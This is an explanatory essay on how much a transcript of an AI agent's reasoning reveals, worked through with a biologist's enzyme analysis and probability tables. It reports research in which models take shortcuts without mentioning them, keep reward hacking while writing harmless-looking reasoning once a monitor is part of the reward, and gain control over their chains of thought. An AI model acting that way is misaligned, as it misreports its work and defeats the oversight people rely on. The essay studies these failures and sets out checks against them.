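Suppose the biologist thinks there is a 20% chance that her agent took a shortcut by basing its choice of curve on her remark. Suppose also that the agent mentions such a shortcut in 25% of the cases where it takes one, which is how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the planted hints it had used, and never mentions one otherwise. In 100 runs like hers, 20 would contain the shortcut. The agent would mention it in 5 of those and stay silent in the other 15, as well as in the 80 runs without a shortcut. A mention would raise the probability of a shortcut from 20% to 100%, but silence would lower it only to about 16%, because 15 of the 95 silent runs contain one.

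The 100% holds only if there are no false mentions. But an agent might write "as you expected, the activity levels off" when it had based that conclusion on the fits, and she might mistake this for an admission that her expectation had influenced the conclusion.

| How often a run without the shortcut seems to mention one | Probability of a shortcut after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|
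| 0% | 100% | 15.8% |
| 1% | 86% | 15.9% |
| 5% | 56% | 16.5% |
| 10% | 38% | 17.2% |
| 25% | 20% | 20.0% |

Even a low rate of false mentions makes a mention much weaker evidence of the shortcut, because four in five runs contain no shortcut and any of them could produce a false mention. If 100 runs without the shortcut produced no false mention, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, and a mention would then raise the probability of a shortcut to only 68%. A search that counts any reference to the biologist's remark as a mention would presumably have a higher rate, because it would flag many runs in which the remark made no difference.

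How much a reader should infer from a transcript that mentions no shortcut depends mainly on how often the model mentions the shortcuts it takes. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, mentioned hints 59% of the time and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary one, 7%. If neither model reports shortcuts it didn't take, a transcript from R1 that mentions none would lower the 20% probability of a shortcut to 9%, while one from V3 would lower it only to 19%.

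Silence across several runs can be stronger evidence than silence in one. If the remark settles the answer either in every run or in none, and an agent swayed by it has an independent 25% chance of mentioning it in each run, ten silent runs would lower the probability that the remark settled the answer to 1.4%. But some models hardly ever mention certain kinds of cue, such as metadata, however often researchers ask, so for those cues ten silent runs are little better evidence than one.

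The same arithmetic applies to typical sentences in a methods section. Suppose an agent writes "I compared both models and the curve fitted better" in 95% of the runs where the comparison determined its choice and in 90% of the runs where it didn't. A reader who thought it 50% likely that the comparison determined the choice should move to 51% after reading that sentence.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways reading a model's reasoning can fail. The text may omit the relevant information, present it in a form that nobody can easily understand, or state it clearly to a reader who still draws the wrong conclusion. The paper regards omission as particularly serious because text that adds nothing to the prompt can't help any reader. More careful reading can correct a misreading, but text that omits the relevant information has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it gives even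 a careful reader no reason to change their mind.

### Tasks too long to do without writing

The rates in this example depend partly on whether the model could have done the task without writing the steps down. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two reasons why a chain of thought might be informative. On some tasks the model needs to write out its reasoning, and on others it merely tends to.

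If a calculation needs more successive steps than a language model can do in one pass, some of it has to go through the text. Within a pass, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones, so to build on a result it reached in a late layer, the model has to write something down and read it back in. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that researchers call how far a model can get in a single pass its depth, and that even the best models can't solve a complex problem in one pass.

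Korbak and colleagues add that people can understand this text by default because models first learn to write from human language, though they acknowledge that a model could in principle give its words private meanings. They also say that only some of the reasoning has to appear. A model could write out the harmless part of a long calculation and keep in its activations the part that a critic would care about.

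This limits how far the argument applies to the enzyme report. The long calculation in her analysis is the curve fitting, which a program does, so a reader can check it in the log. A remark could sway the agent's choice between two curves with very little reasoning, and the agent wouldn't need to write that reasoning down. If the transcript doesn't mention the remark, that is evidence against its influence only to the extent that the agent usually mentions such things. Korbak and colleagues say it is unclear how much the success of reading chains of thought has depended on models needing to write out their reasoning and how much on their habit of doing so, and they don't consider the habit robust.

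Models may also need written steps for fewer tasks. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with recurrent depth, a technique that would make it reveal less of its thinking. A model with recurrent depth runs its activations through some of its layers several times before it produces a token. If a network has 100 layers and runs 50 of them three times, each token gets 200 layers of processing. Some calculations that used to need a written step would then fit in a single pass.

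*Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports a reply from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the company had limited its use of recurrent depth so that Astra's reasoning would stay legible. Several critics Kahn interviewed or quoted were less worried about Astra than about the precedent, since other companies might go further. Pachocki also said that chains of thought could become harder to read for reasons unrelated to architecture, which seems more important for someone reading a transcript. If a model gets better at solving problems in its activations, by whatever means, readers who rely on old measurements of its predecessors will infer too much from what its transcript omits.

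Pachocki co-wrote the Korbak paper. As TNW (2026) points out, the paper asked developers to report how far a model's reasoning can be monitored in their system cards, the documents they publish about its abilities and risks. Outsiders can't measure this well, partly because of what they get to read.

### Raw reasoning or a summary

Someone who runs an open-weight model can read every token it writes, but users of commercial models usually can't. Google's programming guide *Gemini thinking* states that the Gemini interface returns only the final output by default, and that programmers can also request summaries of the model's thoughts.

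A summary can omit a mention that the reasoning contained. If an agent that takes a shortcut mentions it 25% of the time and the summary keeps half of those mentions, the reader sees one in 12.5% of such cases. A summary with no mention then lowers the reader's estimate that the agent took a shortcut from 20% only to 17.9%. If the summary keeps one mention in five, the estimate falls only to 19.2%. Mentions could be especially easy to lose, because a program condensing several pages of working may drop an aside about what the user expects.

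Summaries may also introduce errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared to describe a simulation it had no means of running, but the description came from a summary, so a reader can't tell how much of it was the model's own. The wrong probability the model gave is still solid evidence that something had failed.

Korbak and colleagues neither recommend publishing the raw reasoning text nor advise against it. Publication could help users spot problems, but it would also give developers a reason to train the reasoning to look respectable, to avoid embarrassment or legal trouble. Reasoning trained this way might be less informative than a summary of reasoning that wasn't.

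### Rewarding how the reasoning looks

A reasoning model's chain of thought is useful to read partly because training has mostly ignored its content. Korbak and colleagues compare it to activations in this respect. When training rewards only the answer, the chain of thought can contain things the model has learned to keep out of its replies, such as a plan to cheat. Korbak and colleagues contrast this with older models prompted to think step by step, whose reasoning is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else they write.

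In 2025, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o read the chains of thought of a stronger model, o3-mini, to look for reward hacking in coding tasks (*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*). This could work far better than examining only the model's actions and outputs. But Barez and colleagues report that when the same team made the monitor part of the reward, the models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning and kept cheating.

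Google has since run a version of this experiment by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that usually indicate hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

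Someone who tracked only the words would have wrongly concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. To estimate the error, suppose that initially 20 in 100 runs contained a shortcut, and that shortcuts rose in proportion to the features that indicate them.

| Runs out of 100 | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut, mentioned | 17.8 | 16.0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 2.2 | 9.2 |
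| No shortcut | 80.0 | 74.8 |
| Probability of a shortcut, given silence | 2.7% | 10.9% |

On these assumptions, a transcript from the end of the run that mentions no shortcut is four times as likely to have left one out as a similar transcript from the start. The number of shortcuts the model mentioned fell by only about 10%, so most of the 61% drop in vocabulary must have another cause. The model may have discussed each shortcut more briefly, or stopped discussing shortcuts it considered and rejected.

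This was one small run, and Google did not use it for any production model, but the comparison is good. In a similar run where the model's thoughts were no longer visible to the scoring process, the amount of talk about hacking stayed about the same. The penalty is therefore a much more likely cause of the model's silence about hacking than training in general. The quoted comparison covers only what the model wrote, so it doesn't establish that the penalty increased the cheating itself.

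Developers can also apply this kind of pressure without targeting the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same network writes both the reasoning and the reply, so training a model to write replies that people like may also change its reasoning. A penalty for length may lead a model to leave out steps that mattered. If developers repair every flaw that a chain of thought reveals, they could, over many training runs, favour models whose reasoning doesn't reveal their flaws. A scientist couldn't recognise any of these effects from a single transcript.

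Training can also make a model's reasoning more informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that an objective designed for this purpose worked in several settings, including on models whose reasoning had become less informative. Whether the gains persist through further training is still unknown.

*Drop the Act* tries to reduce the text a model writes after it has settled on an answer. It first trains a probe to detect such text from the activations of the untrained model. During training, the model makes several attempts at each problem and normally learns from how they compare. If the probe's score for an attempt is too high, the model learns nothing from that attempt, whether its answer is right or wrong. In two small models, across maths, coding, tool use and recall questions, this removed 11% to 100% of the targeted text and shortened chains of thought by 4% to 19%, while accuracy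 stayed level or improved.

With such a filter, a model might learn to fool the probe, as the models in the coding experiment learned to fool their monitor. *Drop the Act* reports that the probe's signal held up, and that a separate model also judged more of the reasoning faithful, by 24 percentage points on one set of coding problems. If that separate judge worked from the text, it is a weak safeguard, because it could rate merely plausible reasoning as faithful. If the method works, a sentence in the transcript is more likely to have come before the decision, and so more likely to have influenced it. But the transcript could also contain fewer useful checks, since those also come after the model has settled on an answer.

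### Can a model edit its own reasoning on purpose?

To hide its use of the biologist's remark, a model would have to keep the remark out of its reasoning while still using it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that models were bad at a simpler version of this. The researchers took more than 13,000 tasks from existing benchmarks and added an instruction to each about how to write the reasoning, such as using only lowercase or avoiding certain words. Thirteen reasoning models followed these instructions between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time.

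The conference paper *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 complied only 5% of the time with instructions about what its reasoning could contain. One such instruction was to reason about a genetics problem without using the word "chromosome". The models in the study understood the instructions, since they often wrote that they were failing to comply and then went on failing. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning improved their control only slightly.

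Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and further reinforcement learning reduced it. One open model's control fell by more than a factor of ten over its training.

These results make deliberate concealment less likely in the models tested, but they provide much less evidence about omission. Claude 3.7 Sonnet left out three-quarters of the hints it used without being asked to, and leaving something out by default requires no control. So it would be a mistake to use 5% or 15% as the chance that a model stays silent in the shortcut example. OpenAI also presents the test as a proxy, because following an instruction about lowercase letters isn't the same as hiding a motive.

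Six months later, the reassuring part of the finding no longer held for OpenAI's newest model. *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which gives a success rate of 60.9% on reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens. At that length, GPT-5.5 Thinking had succeeded 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%. Cheng adds that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro had even more control than the models current in October 2026, which nobody knew when it came out because the test did not exist yet. So a reader can't assume that a model is unable to shape its reasoning just because most models in the March study were.

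### A warning sign or an explanation

Researchers looking at much the same evidence describe written reasoning very differently. Barez and colleagues hold that it is not an explanation unless someone has verified it. Korbak and colleagues call it imperfect but still want developers to rely on it as one of several layers of oversight. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind count among their team's achievements the field's move away from the belief that "chain of thought is often unfaithful".

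Much of this disagreement disappears in the shortcut example. If an agent mentions 25% of the shortcuts it takes and rarely mentions one it didn't take, reading the transcript is well worth the trouble for catching shortcuts but nearly useless for ruling them out. Korbak and colleagues mostly want to catch misconduct, and they acknowledge that harmless-looking reasoning isn't strong evidence of safety when the model didn't need to write its reasoning down. Barez and colleagues ask whether a doctor or an engineer can take the account as the reason for a decision, and they still recommend using chains of thought for monitoring.

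Barez and colleagues don't demand that the text list every internal computation, only that it correctly describe the causes that mattered. They also sort failures by what a reader can still get from the text:

- When a bias in the prompt drives the answer and the text gives other reasons, they call the text actively misleading.
- When a model writes 16 for the long side of the triangle and then quietly uses the correct 13, they call it partially useful. The reader can find the slip without any access to the model.
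- When a model reaches its answer by an internal shortcut and writes out a standard method, they call the text useful once someone has validated it, because it is "lossy, not false".

The last verdict seems too lenient for one of the researchers' own examples. Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 was that it carried the 1. They found no trace of that procedure, so the explanation did more than leave out part of the method.

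Barez and colleagues make the right demand for a scientific report, because a methods section has to explain the work well enough for other scientists to repeat it and guess where it might break down. A supervisor who skims a hundred transcripts for signs of trouble is doing something closer to what Korbak and colleagues have in mind, and can tolerate many false alarms if it is easy to run the agent again.

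Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling this text "thought" misleads people about what it is, partly because models trained on corrupted or irrelevant reasoning can do about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. That is true of some tasks, but not of the longest school-style problems that Kambhampati's own group studied.

The objection to the word still holds, though. Google's guide calls its summaries "thought summaries" and describes them as insights into the model's "internal reasoning process". A reader who accepts that description assumes the text has a high likelihood ratio before anyone has measured it. "Working" would be a better word, since teachers who ask pupils to show their working know that some will have copied the answer and filled in the steps.

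### An order for checking a scientific transcript

In *Research with AI Agents*, Lotz and Wenzel (2026) warn that the records of complex agents are usually too long for a person to review. It therefore makes sense to start with checks that take little effort and don't depend on how candid the model's account is. For the enzyme report, the checks could go in the following order.

1. Before the run, write down what would count as levelling off, for instance that the curve must beat the line by a set margin on all 200 points. This prepares for the question of whether the conclusion follows from the evidence. Lotz and Wenzel find that agents save the most effort where people can check the result against a criterion they fixed in advance. If the agent writes its own test, someone has to ask whether it tests the right thing.
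2. Match each reported step to a tool call and its output. This answers whether the steps happened. If the log is complete and contains no call that draws a plot, the agent drew no plot, and no estimate of its mention rate is needed. The biologist should also read the code behind the important numbers, because a program can print invented ones.
3. Refit both models, with and without the four dropped points. This tests whether the conclusion follows. She would do well to do it before she reads the agent's argument, since Lotz and Wenzel note that people tend to confirm what automated systems have decided. If the report also explains why the curve fits, she can test that explanation under conditions the agent didn't use to support it. She should open the papers it cites as well. According to Lotz and Wenzel, between a quarter and a half of the citations from current models with web search point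 to a real and relevant source that doesn't support the specific claim.
4. Search the fullest version of the reasoning available for any influence that the report leaves out. This bears on whether the account names the factors that mattered. A mention of her remark is a good reason to investigate. If she finds none, she should hardly change her mind.
5. Run the agent again with a different remark, and then with different data, which is more informative than withholding the file. This tests directly for an influence that the agent may never mention, and the result doesn't depend on its candour.
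6. Cut the reasoning short or edit it, and see whether the agent still chooses the curve. This addresses whether the written reasoning affected the conclusion. It comes last because it takes many runs and access to the reasoning itself, and because a model that corrects an inserted error can look the same as one that never read it.

How far down the list she needs to go depends on what she wants from the agent. If she has one enzyme and her own fits support the curve, she can use the curve without knowing how the agent chose it. Her paper should then describe those fits and omit the agent's account of its choice.

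If she plans to give the agent 500 enzymes, she can't refit them all by hand, so she will be relying on how it chooses which measurements to fit. Lotz and Wenzel compare an agent's fixed tools to a laboratory analyser, which technicians validate against reference standards and then don't recheck at every use. She could validate the curve-fitting program the same way. The agent's choices of measurements are harder to validate because they can differ with every dataset. To check them, she would need to rerun a sample of the 500 with altered remarks and altered data, and see which points the agent drops each time.
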